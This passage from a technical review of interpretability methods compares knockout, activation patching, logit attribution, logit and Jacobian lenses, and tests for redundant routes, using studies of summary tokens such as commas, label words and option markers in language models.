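Tigges and colleagues also tested Pythia-2.8b on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews. They added "Review Sentiment:" to each review and kept only the reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

These experiments first looked for a single direction in the residual stream that represents sentiment. They trained the direction so that swapping the component along it between a positive and a negative text changes the model's answer. They then deleted only that component from each vector, either at every token or only at the commas. A separate test replaced the whole vector at each comma with the average comma vector.

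| Intervention | Fall in accuracy (points) | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction removed at every token | 38 | 71% |
| Sentiment direction removed at commas | 18 | 18% |
| Whole comma vector replaced by the average | 19 | 17% |
| Random directions removed at every token | less than 1 | less than 1% |

Tigges and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the sentiment direction's effect passes through the commas. This is right for accuracy (18 out of 38, or 47%), but the commas account for only a quarter of the effect on the logit difference (18 out of 71).

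The two measures can disagree because accuracy depends only on which answer has the higher logit. Suppose ten reviews are all classified correctly, two with a logit difference of 0.5 and eight with a difference of 4, for an average of 3.3. An intervention that lowers each difference by 0.6 reduces the average by 18% and flips the two close cases. One that lowers each difference by 2.34 reduces the average by 71% but flips only the same two. The smaller intervention therefore has the same effect as the larger one when measured by accuracy, but only about a quarter of the effect when measured by logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about such thresholds and trust the logit difference most where measures conflict, so a quarter is the safer figure here.

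A quarter is still a lot for tokens with no meaning of their own, especially since the test included every comma, even those that didn't close a phrase expressing an opinion. The results also help with the question the party story left open. Removing one direction did about as much harm as replacing the whole comma vector, so the information the model uses from commas in this task seems to be mostly the verdict, not a copy of particular words. As a further control, removing the direction at an equal number of other neutral words would show whether commas are special.

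### Summaries that depend on one another

The label-word experiments suggested that each label collects information about its own example and that the output position then reads from the labels. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) tested whether these two steps are enough to explain how a model uses its examples. They gave Google's small Gemma-2 2B model lists of input and output words, such as "Peru" and "Lima", followed by a new input. A tab separated each input from its output, and a line break separated the examples. The five tasks were to copy a word, capitalise it, give a verb's past tense, name a country's capital and name an athlete's sport.

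Their intervention combines knockout with patching. To cut the link from position A to position B, they replaced the keys and values that B reads from A with those from a prompt whose inputs and outputs were all random words. They did this in every layer and head at once, while other positions still read A's original keys and values. Unlike a mask, this still lets B attend to A. It removes only the information that differs between the two prompts, so B keeps what they share, such as the separators.

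Bakalova and colleagues first kept only the links that the label-word account needs. Each output word could read its own input, and the last separator, where the model predicts the answer, could read the output words and the new input. They call this the parallel circuit, because it handles every example separately. They then added links from each input to the next input and from each output to the next output. With ten examples in the prompt, the accuracies were:

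| Task | Full model | Links through earlier separators cut | Parallel circuit | Parallel circuit plus links to the next example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100% | 92% | 96% | 96% |
| Past tense | 99% | 92% | 93% | 94% |
| Athlete's sport | 91% | 93% | 80% | 87% |
| Country's capital | 88% | 85% | 41% | 80% |
| Capitalisation | 99% | 91% | 55% | 94% |

The parallel circuit comes close to the full model on copying and the past tense, but it fails on capitals and capitalisation. In those two tasks, the output words have to receive information from earlier examples before the last separator attends to them. A gradient-based search for the heads involved placed most of the transfer between examples in the lower half of the model, and most of the last separator's attention to the output words in the middle and upper layers.

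The test sets had 100 items each, so gaps of a few points mean little. Links other than the added ones can also raise accuracy. On capitals, letting inputs read earlier outputs raised it to 82%, about as much as letting them read earlier inputs did.

Bakalova and colleagues tested what each link carries by replacing its keys and values with those from prompts that preserved some properties and changed others. The links from the output words to the last separator carry the rule rather than the particular words. Examples of the same task with other words worked just as well, but wrong pairs, such as Canada with Beijing, destroyed performance on four tasks. The exception was the athlete task, where pairing any athlete with any sport was nearly good enough. The links between inputs mainly carry the type of input, such as countries, and those between outputs carry the type of output and sometimes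 the rule.

Patching only the keys or only the queries made almost no difference as long as the replacements came from the same task. On capitals, accuracy was 80% without a patch and 81% with either one. The last separator therefore doesn't pick out the examples that most resemble the new input. This differs from Gao and Gao's result, in which keys select the label whose class matches. The tasks may explain the difference. A classifier has to choose one of the labels already in the prompt, whereas the capital of a new country isn't in the prompt, so the model needs the rule.

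For the label-word account, this means that output words do serve as summary positions, but their summaries are not independent. The original isolation experiment could not have shown this because it cut each label off from the preceding examples and its own text at the same time.

The separators, by contrast, carried little that the model couldn't get elsewhere, although they are neutral tokens much like the commas in Pythia. Bakalova and colleagues note that an earlier study found a drop after zeroing links through such tokens. They suggest these links may only signal that the prompt follows a template, and that zeroing removes this signal while their own corruption preserves it. The earlier study also used the word "label" as its separator, so the two results need not conflict.

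The exchange between examples mattered more when the examples were ambiguous. Some English verbs, such as "put", have the same form in the present and the past, so they also fit the copying task. With seven such verbs among the ten examples, the full model still got 95% right, but the parallel circuit fell to 56%. Adding the links to the next example raised it only to 68%. Reaching 90% took a larger set of links, including some through the separators.

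Bakalova and colleagues tested whether the model depends on information about the past-tense task passing from the clear examples to the ambiguous ones. They replaced the vectors that the last separator receives from the ambiguous examples with vectors from a prompt in which every example was ambiguous, and accuracy stayed at 90%. They then replaced the vectors it receives from the three clear examples with vectors from a prompt in which every example was clear, and accuracy fell to 46%. The vectors from the clear examples must therefore carry information that the other examples are ambiguous, apparently so that the clear examples' evidence for the past tense can outweigh the evidence for copying.

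## Logit attribution and what it can see

Direct logit attribution needs only the ordinary run, while knockout and patching change the model and run it again. It divides the logit difference at the end of the film review among the layers and heads that added to the representation of the last "was".

### From a sum of vectors to a sum of scores

The final stream at the output position $N$ is the token's starting vector plus everything the $L$ layers added there:

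$$x_N^{L} = x_N^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a_N^{l} + m_N^{l}\right)$$

The model then normalises this vector, dividing it by a scale $\sigma$ that depends on its size, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. Let $d$ be the unembedding row for "bad" minus the row for "good", with the fixed parts of the normalisation folded in. Leaving out constant bias terms,

$$\text{LD} = \frac{d^{\top} x_N^{L}}{\sigma} = \frac{d^{\top} x_N^{0}}{\sigma} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\frac{d^{\top} a_N^{l}}{\sigma} + \frac{d^{\top} m_N^{l}}{\sigma}\right)$$

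The scale $\sigma$ depends on all the components together, so the analyst fixes it at its value from that run. Each component's share is then its dot product with $d$, divided by $\sigma$.

Suppose the stream has two coordinates, the starting vector is zero, and two heads and an MLP write to the stream at the last "was". The unembedding rows are (3, 1) for "bad" and (1, 2) for "good", so $d$ is (2, −1). The outputs of the heads and the MLP add up to (8, 8), whose root mean square is $\sigma = 8$.

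| Component | Vector added | Dot product with $d$ | Share of the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (6, 2) | 10 | 1.25 |
| Head B | (−2, 4) | −8 | −1.00 |
| MLP | (4, 2) | 6 | 0.75 |
| Sum | (8, 8) | 8 | 1.00 |

Holding the scale fixed can misestimate the effect of removing a head. According to the table, removing head A should lower the logit difference from 1 to −0.25. But the remaining vector, (2, 6), is shorter, so $\sigma$ falls to 4.47 and the logit difference is actually −0.45, even with no later layers whose outputs could change.

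*TPA* (2025) points out that the changes in probability computed for separate heads do not add up to the change from the whole attention layer.

Head A's share is 125% of the total, which is possible because head B opposes it. This cancellation is much larger in real models. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) divided predictions among individual MLP units and single channels of attention heads. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net. A prediction seemed to rest on 3,000 to 200,000 components when measured against the total of all absolute contributions, but on only dozens when measured against the net.

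### Splitting a head by the position it reads

A head's output is a sum over the positions it reads, so its share divides further. The part that arrives at the output position from position $j$ through head $h$ in layer $l$ is

$$c_j^{l,h} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, A_{Nj}^{l,h}\; d^{\top} W_O^{l,h} v_j^{l,h}$$

*Who is In Charge?* (2025) gives an efficient method for computing this. It carries $d$ back through $W_O$ once per head, takes its dot product with the value at each position, and multiplies the result by the attention weight. The formula resembles saliency flow, but it keeps the sign and leaves out whatever later layers do with the information.

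The head in the earlier example delivered 1.3 units of evidence for "bad", with "dull" scoring 1.0 and the comma 0.3. Adding the comma's scores over all heads in a layer gives the total evidence arriving from the comma in that layer, and layers with large totals are candidate read layers.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) used this split in *Summing Up the Facts* to study factual recall in Pythia-2.8b, with prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads got more than ten times as much of their contribution from the subject as from the relation. For relation heads the ratio was reversed, and "mixed" heads drew on both. An unsplit score would have hidden these differences. The relation heads raised the scores of many countries at once, whatever the landmark was.

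A high edge score therefore doesn't show that the edge carries the fact under study. The comma might push the output slightly towards "bad" in any review. Subtracting the same edge's score on the "great" prompt removes this constant effect.

Edge scores also record the position a head read information from, which may not be where the information originated. Chughtai and colleagues warn that this can mislead in longer texts, where models may store information on intermediate tokens. It helps with finding a summary, because edge scores credit the comma with a verdict collected there. But they credit only the last position on the route. In the story about Carl and Jack, heads at "Jack" and "feels" read from the comma, and heads at "very" then read from those two words. Edge scores at "very" would credit "Jack" and "feels", even if everything useful had passed through the comma. They would also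 credit "dull" if the comma only steered attention towards it.

### Why write layers do not appear

Heads that write into the comma have no direct effect on the prediction, so logit attribution assigns them no contribution. If one head writes the verdict there in layer 5 and another reads it in layer 9, logit attribution assigns the whole contribution to layer 9.

Multiplying the layer-5 vector by $d$ would mean little, because the model applies the unembedding at the comma only to predict the word after it. A head in layer 9 reads the comma through its own value matrix, which may respond to quite different directions. Oskin scored what components in the middle of a model pass to later ones. The scores had a correlation of −0.02 when measured through the unembedding and 0.28 when measured along the directions the receiving layer reads.

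Once the reading head is known, its weights can supply the missing direction. Carrying $d$ back through that head gives

$$e = W_V^{\top} W_O^{\top} d$$

With attention weights and normalisation again held fixed, the dot product of $e$ with each vector added to the comma before layer 9 measures how much that vector contributes to what the head collects there. Elhage and colleagues call such products of one layer's output weights and a later layer's input weights "virtual weights".

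*DePass* (2025) extends attribution through the whole model by dividing every token's stream into parts, one for each input token, and carrying them through all the layers. At the end, each part of the output position's stream has its own share of the logit. The parts at the comma could also show in which layers content from "dull" arrives. The parts add up across an attention layer only if the attention weights are taken as given, so the method would still miss steering.

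### A head whose output is erased

Attribution assumes that what a component writes stays in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some heads and MLPs free up space by reading earlier content and writing its negative. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) reports a clear case of this in GELU-4L, a four-layer model.

Janiak and colleagues tracked the output $b$ of one first-layer head through the residual stream $x$ with the projection ratio $x \cdot b / \lVert b \rVert^2$, which is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if it is gone. The ratio stayed near 1 through the first two layers. In the third, six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the output. When the researchers subtracted the first head's output from the values those six heads read, the ratio after that layer's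 attention was 0.91 instead of 0.12, so the removal depended on the six heads reading that output.

Attribution gives the writer head and the eraser heads large scores of opposite sign. If the writer scores +3 and the erasers total −2.7, the net contribution of 0.3 is correct, but a list of the most important heads would include all of them. Over many predictions, the two scores had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasers cancelled about 61% of the writer's apparent contribution.

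The misleading scores can look meaningful. When GELU-4L completes "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom", the first-layer head gets a high attribution score for favouring "bottom" over "top". But the score hardly changed when Janiak and colleagues gave that head input from unrelated text, because its output happens to point towards "bottom" whatever the prompt is about. Four other heads lost their high scores under the same test.

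Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, so that constant contributions cancel, and also using activation patching. Subtracting the score on the counterfactual prompt should help for the same reason. Erased content may still have been useful, since other components may have read it first. The evidence covers one head in one small model. Attribution can also disagree with ablation because of self-repair.

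### The logit lens at a summary position

The logit lens looks at the summary position itself. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

$$\text{lens}_l(i) = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(W_U \operatorname{norm}(x_i^{l})\right)$$

The result is a ranking of the vocabulary. If "bad" or "boring" ranks high at the comma in the middle layers, the comma probably holds information about the verdict. The last layers are less useful because they prepare the model's prediction of the word after the comma.

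Geva and colleagues used this lens to look for words related to the subject at the last token of its name. They counted a word as related if it was among the uncommon words in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The attributes rate is the share of the lens's top 50 words that are related. In both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the rate at this token rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at the first subject token, the token after the name or the output position.

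The name's tokens account for only part of this. Before the first layer, the best single token in each name had an average rate of 19.3% in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J.

The rate measures loose relatedness, though. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the lens showed "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The rate also doesn't show that the model uses these words. The evidence that it does comes from the knockouts, where blocking attention to the subject did the most damage in the same range of layers.

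*A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* uses the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" to explain why a vector in the middle of a model can be readable as output words. The model retrieves "basketball" at "Jordan", well before it has to output the word. In other texts, "basketball" is the next word. If the model represents it in the same direction in both cases, the unembedding can partly recover it at "Jordan".

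### Summaries without a word of their own

A summary doesn't have to be in words the model could output. The pointer "done up to panel 4" has no token of its own. The rule "give the capital", which output words carry in Bakalova and colleagues' prompts, doesn't have one either.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested the lens on function vectors, which encode a task rather than an answer. Each vector is the average final-token stream from prompts with worked examples minus the average from prompts without them. Adding the vector to the stream makes the model perform the task. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, adding the vector worked even though the lens almost never found the right answer at any layer of the unsteered model. That comparison is weak, because the unsteered stream doesn't contain the vector. Stronger evidence is that even vectors that produced over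 90% correct answers decoded to incoherent lists of words. On the tasks where the lens had failed, adding the vectors to Llama and Gemma models also barely changed the lens's readings.

Logit attribution can also fail when the format of representations changes between layers. The logit lens produced no interpretable output for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) attributes part of the difficulty to "representational drift", meaning that layers may represent the same feature differently. The tuned lens corrects for this with a map for each layer, trained to match the model's final output.

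Because of this training target, the map can learn that a vector representing one thing usually leads to a certain answer, and so show that answer before the model has computed it. A search for the write layer would then place it too early.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, uses derivatives instead. Its Jacobian lens multiplies the stream by

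$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{t'}^{L}}{\partial x_t^{l}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

before the unembedding, averaging over positions and 1,000 texts. The logit lens is the special case where $J_l$ is the identity matrix. The average includes later positions $t'$, which suits a comma, whose content mostly matters to later words.

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists of 80 words and decoded its middle layers at each comma, counting a list word as present if it ranked in the top 25 at any of those layers. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present at a time. When they all came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 were present once the model had read the first few, including words it hadn't reached yet. The commas apparently hold the category rather than a record of the items, but the test included no intervention to show that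 the model uses the category information stored there.

The words a fitted lens displays depend partly on the texts used to fit it. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted separate Jacobian lenses to Ministral-3-8B on English and Chinese texts. At one layer, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens on every prompt, whereas two lenses fitted on the same language differed on at most 10% of prompts.

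A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property, such as positive or negative, directly from the stream, without using the vocabulary. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can succeed by memorising each word's label, so researchers compare it with one trained on random labels for each word. This is less of a worry at a comma, where the token is always the same. If a probe there can identify the verdict in new reviews, attention must have brought in something related to that verdict.

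### Decodable and used

A property is decodable if a lens or a probe can recover it, and used if changing it changes the answer. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, separated the two in a task with a known solution. They trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets, where the right closing bracket depends on the most recent unclosed one. Probes could recover the nesting depth, but removing the directions that encoded it did not lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single attention edge to the matching bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point for blocking a random edge.

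A model can use the same content in one task and not in another. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the Jacobian lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in four tasks. Replacing the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one changed the language the model reported and switched its example of an author in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into it.

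A model can fail to use decodable content even when the task requires it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 74% of one set of trials that a model answered wrongly.

This affects attempts to identify the layer where a summary forms by finding where it becomes readable. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects and give their answer from a special summary token. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from that token with about 90% accuracy, but patching the token had a limited effect, probably because attention was still writing to it. The object tokens influenced the answer in the middle layers, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, the count was easy to read from the object tokens, but changing them no longer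 affected the answer.

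## Redundant routes

A redundant route is a second path that already carries the same content in the undisturbed model. In the film review, information may reach the last "was" both from the verdict stored at the comma and directly from "dull". If either is enough to produce "bad", blocking only one changes nothing, and an experimenter who blocks only the comma may wrongly conclude that the model has no summary there. Self-repair can produce similar results, but the compensation starts only after the intervention.

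Duplication can occur at any step between the source and the output:

| What is duplicated | Example in the film review | Single block that may show nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The route | "was" reads "dull" as well as the comma | "was" reading the comma |
| The write layer | Heads in layers 10 and 12 both move the verdict to the comma | The comma reading "dull" in layer 10 |
| The head | Two heads in layer 12 both move the verdict to the comma | The comma reading "dull" through one of these heads |
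| The summary token | "overall" collects the verdict too | All later positions reading the comma |

Several redundant routes can occur together. In the prompts that Bakalova and colleagues studied, for example, any of ten output words could supply the same rule. A research review in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a similar case in models that write out their reasoning before answering. Parallel pathways write the answer at the output position, but each collects it from a different part of the text, such as the question, the worked examples or the model's own reasoning.

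### When a single block shows nothing

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish three ways in which components can combine. Two of them are the OR and AND gates described earlier. In the third, the ADDER, each component contributes its own share. With the intact score set to 1 and two equal routes, the results are:

| Intervention | Either suffices (OR) | Both needed (AND) | Shares add up (ADDER) |
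|---|---|---|---|
| Block the comma route | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Block the direct route | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Block both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A joint block reveals what single blocks miss. If $E$ is the fall in the score, the interaction between the routes is

$$I = E_{\text{both}} - E_{\text{comma}} - E_{\text{direct}}$$

The interaction is the effect of intervening on both routes minus the sum of the effects of intervening on each alone. It is 1 for the OR gate, −1 for the AND gate and 0 for the ADDER. In the story about Carl and Jack, it was 75 − 38 − 37 = 0, so the phrases and their commas behaved like an ADDER. Qwen3-VL lost 0.3% and 9.4% of the answers when the two routes were cut separately and 74.7% when both were cut, an interaction of 65 percentage points.

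Accuracy can make an ADDER look like an OR gate. Suppose each route adds 3 to the logit difference and the rest of the model subtracts 1, so the intact difference is 5. Blocking one route leaves 2, and the answer is still right. Blocking both leaves −1, and the answer is wrong. Judged by accuracy, either route seems to suffice, but the logit difference falls by 3 when either route is blocked and by 6 when both are, so the effects add with no interaction.

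Redundant routes may usually be additive. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that causes in neural networks generally add up, and that nobody had yet shown a true case of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. A graded measure can detect additive routes one at a time, whereas a true OR gate stays hidden until both routes are blocked.

Saturation lies between the two cases. If two heads each add 3 to the input of a unit with a logistic response, its output is 0.998. Removing one head lowers the output to 0.953, but removing both lowers it to 0.5. Each head therefore appears almost irrelevant when removed alone, even on a graded measure.

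### The cost of joint blocks

A model with 448 attention heads has 100,128 pairs of heads and far too many larger sets to test them all. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset, but only within small groups of neurons. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high, perhaps because a small change is enough to flip a low-confidence answer.

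*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) samples sets of components instead of listing every set. If a sampled set contains two components that compensate for each other, patching the set reveals their joint effect. The method scales poorly to large models because each component requires many sampled sets, and each set requires its own run.

A less compute-intensive approach combines corrupting, which finds AND gates, with restoring, which finds OR gates. Chen and colleagues run both searches on the same model and assign a connection to an OR gate if only restoring finds it, to an AND gate if only corrupting finds it, and to an ADDER if both do.

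The AND, OR and ADDER labels were checked in GPT-2 small, on the task with "Mary" and "John", by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing a single OR connection had little effect. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections did clearly more damage than removing one. The OR gates almost always joined connections from heads with the same function, while the AND gates usually joined different functions. Heads that appear to do the same job are therefore good candidates for blocking together.

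The labels depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the corrupting search keeps many more than the other, some additive connections will appear only there and be mislabeled as parts of AND gates. Chen and colleagues keep the same number of connections in both searches, which reduces the problem but doesn't guarantee that the labels are right.

For a suspected summary, the number of combinations is usually manageable because the experimenter has particular tokens in mind. Four candidate tokens give 15 sets to block, but blocking all four and then reopening each one alone takes only five runs. If the answer returns whichever one is reopened, the tokens are redundant. As with single blocks, a control should block the same number of unrelated tokens.

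### Giving the routes different answers

An experimenter can give redundant routes conflicting values instead of silencing them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a system of two internal nodes to show why this helps. Both $A$ and $B$ copy an input $X$, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. On ordinary inputs, the output always equals $X$. An account that includes only $A$ predicts this perfectly, and so does one that includes only $B$. The two accounts are the same size, so preferring the smallest one doesn't help choose between them.

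If $X$ is 0 but $A$ is set to 1, the output becomes 1, which contradicts the account with only $B$. Setting $B$ to 1 instead contradicts the account with only $A$. The routes were indistinguishable before only because they had always carried the same content.

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, compared blocking with conflict in Qwen3-VL-4B. The model had to name an object, locate it relative to another object, or locate it in the image. Visual information can reach the final token directly from the image or through the words of the question.

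The knockouts blocked one step at a time in all layers. The conflict test ran the same question with an image that had a different answer, saved the vectors at the text tokens, and inserted them into the original run in every layer, so that the text carried a different answer from the image.

| Task and images | Final token blocked from image (points) | Text blocked from image (points) | Answers that follow the text in a conflict |
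|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object, synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Name the object, natural | +1.4 | −2.7 | 3.3% |
| Relative position, synthetic | 0.0 | −10.5 | 98.0% |
| Relative position, natural | −1.5 | −34.9 | 91.4% |
| Position in image, synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Position in image, natural | +3.6 | −18.3 | 89.9% |

In the first row, neither block changes accuracy, so knockout doesn't reveal the route. The model does need the image, because its accuracy is only 24.5% without one. By contrast, the conflict gives a clear result, because every answer follows the image.

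The text tokens nevertheless contain the answer. Salazar and colleagues replaced the image with random noise and inserted the text vectors from a run with the real image. The model correctly named all the synthetic objects and 81.9% of the natural ones. Those vectors came from an undisturbed run, so they contained the answer before any damage, as the definition of a redundant route requires.

Salazar and colleagues conclude that the model normally names objects by the direct route and uses the text only as a fallback. But a conflict between the routes shows only which one has more influence, so the text might always add some evidence that the image outweighs. When they patched layer by layer, they found no effect from the text in this task, which argues against a large contribution. However, they measured probabilities, which can hide a small contribution when the model is confident.

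The main route also depends on the prompt, so a route found with one form of question may not be the main one with another. When the question listed the possible answers, patching the text tokens did have a substantial effect on naming objects, although accuracy was about the same.

### Names and descriptions in a decision model

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) combined knockout, joint removal and conflict in one model, Laya. Laya is an encoder with 28 layers and 421 million parameters that answers multiple-choice questions about a text in a single pass. A marker token precedes each option's name and one-sentence description. The model computes a score for each option from the vector at its marker and selects the option with the highest score. Attention runs in both directions, so a marker can collect information from the name and description that follow it.

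In the terms used so far, the name and description are source positions. The marker is both the summary and the output position, so the search is for write layers. (Two small extra layers after the encoder mix the tokens once more, but skipping them lowered accuracy only from 90.3% to 89.4%.)

Khan and colleagues tested five versions of the model, mainly one that they had fine-tuned for these tasks. On 951 questions, it gave these results:

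| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Intact | 86.4% |
| Descriptions deleted | 83.8% |
| Markers blocked from reading their own names in all layers | 86.3% |
| Both | 12.7% |

The losses are 2.6 points, 0.1 points and 73.7 points, so the interaction is 71 points. On these questions, the model needs either the name or the description but seldom both. Joint removal also leaves accuracy below the 25% or so expected from random guessing, so it apparently makes the model favour the wrong options as well as removing information.

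### The name swap

To make the two sources disagree, Khan and colleagues moved each name to the next option's description. Suppose a customer complains about being charged twice, and the options are as follows (the wording is invented):

| Description | Original name | Name after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Charges and refunds | billing | other |
| Faults and error messages | technical | billing |
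| Anything else | other | technical |

After the swap, a model that relies on descriptions still picks the first option, while one that relies on names picks the second, because that option is now called "billing". The name-following rate is the share of answers that go to the option that now has the originally correct name.

The fine-tuned model followed the name on 58.8% of all questions, and on 66.9% of the 320 questions that Khan and colleagues used for their interventions. They blocked attention from each marker to its own option's name or description, in windows of four layers and in all layers:

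| What the markers cannot read | Name followed after the swap | Correct with original names |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 66.9% | 90.3% |
| Name, layers 14–17 | 16.2% | 90.0% |
| Name, all layers | 3.8% | 90.6% |
| Description, layers 14–17 | 86.2% | 88.4% |
| Description, all layers | 88.1% | 88.4% |

The block in layers 14 to 17 removes about three quarters of the name-following but hardly changes accuracy with the original names, so these edges would have seemed irrelevant in a test where names and descriptions didn't conflict. Blocking the descriptions increases name-following, so the two sources compete in the same layers.

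The effect was also specific to these edges. Blocking the markers from reading the question, the other options or the text changed name-following by at most 5.9 points in any window. The block in layers 14 to 17 still lowered name-following from 75.0% to 19.4% on two sets of options that had not been used to choose the components.

The description tokens can also attend to the name, which might have created an indirect route. This route stayed open when the markers could not attend to the name in any layer, but the name-following rate was only 3.8%. The indirect route therefore has little effect by itself.

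A similar conclusion about the text is less secure. Accuracy stayed at 90.3% when the markers could not read the text in any encoder layer, and Khan and colleagues conclude that the markers don't need to read it directly. However, the markers could still read the text in the two extra layers after the encoder. Skipping those layers also had little effect, but each experiment blocked only one route. Only blocking both together would show whether one route compensates for the other.

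### Several layers and many heads

When the name was blocked in one layer at a time, name-following fell most in layer 16, by 41.2 points. Blocking it in layer 13, 17 or 20 lowered the rate by at least five points. Khan and colleagues describe the reading as redundant across layers. But blocking layer 16 alone produces about four fifths of the 50.7-point effect of blocking layers 14 to 17, which looks more like one main write layer with several smaller ones.

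The questions without descriptions give better evidence for redundancy. Blocking the names in layers 14 to 17 still left 61.5% of answers correct, and blocking them in layers 12 to 19 left 46.9%. Accuracy fell to 12.7% only when the names were blocked in every layer. Other layers therefore bring in enough information about the name to decide many questions when there is no competing description. In the swap, the description outweighs this weakened signal, so the test identifies only the layers needed for the name to outweigh the description, not all the layers that bring in information about the name.

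The work is also spread over many heads. Khan and colleagues replaced each head's output by its average, one head at a time. The most important head lowered name-following by only 8.8 points, and the top ten together held 29% of the summed effect of all 448 heads. On the two sets of options that had not been used for the ranking, the results were:

| Heads replaced | Name followed after the swap | Correct with original names |
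|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Top 10 | 66.9% | 87.5% |
| Top 20 | 65.0% | 87.2% |
| Top 40 | 40.6% | 74.7% |
| Top 80 | 29.4% | 41.9% |
| Random 80 | 66.8% | 85.2% |

The last column covers all 320 questions. Replacing enough heads to suppress the shortcut also ruins the model's ordinary performance, whereas blocking the right edges doesn't. A head can do other work besides carrying names, and replacing its output removes that work too.

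The ranking may also have missed important heads, because it is based on replacing one head at a time. If two heads carry the same name to the marker, replacing either one may have little effect because the other still carries it. Head 1 in layer 16 may be an example. It puts 74.8% of its attention from the markers on their own names, more than any other head, but it isn't among the 20 heads with the largest effects. Another head in the same layer puts 71.8% of its attention on those names and has the largest effect. Replacing both heads together would show whether they overlap.

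Attention weights predicted fairly well which layers were important, but did not predict which heads were. Across the four-layer windows, the correlation between attention to the name and the effect of blocking it was 0.73, though this is only suggestive because it rests on 13 overlapping windows. Across heads, the correlation between attention to the name and the effect of replacing the head was 0.01. This low correlation has another explanation besides redundancy. Of the 20 heads with the largest effects, 16 put less than 3% of their attention from the markers on the names, so they must influence the answer in some other way, perhaps by preparing the name tokens for other heads to read.

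### When the markers have the name

Patching gave similar layers. Khan and colleagues saved vectors from the run with the original names and inserted them into the run with swapped names. They measured how much of the lost margin this restored, where the margin is the score of the option with the right description minus the best competing score. For the sets of options used to choose the components, the results were:

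| Vectors restored after layer | 12 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Names | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

Restoring the markers after layer 12 hardly helps, because they still attend to the swapped names in later layers. Restoring them after layer 16 repairs nearly everything. The curve for the names falls over the same range, as expected if the content is moving from the names to the markers. The change is more gradual on the other two sets of options, where restoring the markers gives 0.03 after layer 12, 0.70 after layer 16 and 0.96 after layer 20.

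The two rows also show that the patches' effects overlap. If each patch repaired a separate share of the margin, the values in a column would add up to about 1. They do after layer 12, but after layer 16 they add up to 1.46, and restoring either the markers or the names alone repairs more than half of the damage. By then the markers already hold most of the needed information, and the layers above can still correct them by reading from the names again. This suggests some redundancy even on a graded measure, although the margin is not strictly additive because the strongest competitor can change.

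A probe gave a very different location, identifying the name from the marker's vector with at least 90% accuracy from layer 0 onward. But blocking the markers from reading the names in windows within layers 0 to 7 changed name-following by at most 0.6 points. Evidently, either the early layers bring in the name's identity long before the marker receives what determines the decision, or later layers bring in the same information again.

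### A route that survives retraining

Khan and colleagues also trained a version of the model on examples in which they had randomised the names and moved some to the wrong descriptions. This version followed the name on only 11.2% of the 320 swapped questions, which might suggest that training had removed the route from the names to the markers.

Blocking the descriptions in layers 14 to 17, however, raised name-following to 55.9%, and blocking them in all layers raised it to 68.8%. A second model with randomised names, trained without two of the four sets of options, behaved the same way. Both models still used information from the names, but the descriptions normally outweighed it.

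From the swap alone, one might have wrongly concluded that the retrained model had stopped using names. The same mistake is possible with Salazar and colleagues' experiment on naming objects, where the image won every conflict with the text. A conflict test should therefore include a run with the winning route blocked, to show whether the losing route still carries an answer.

### How far the result extends

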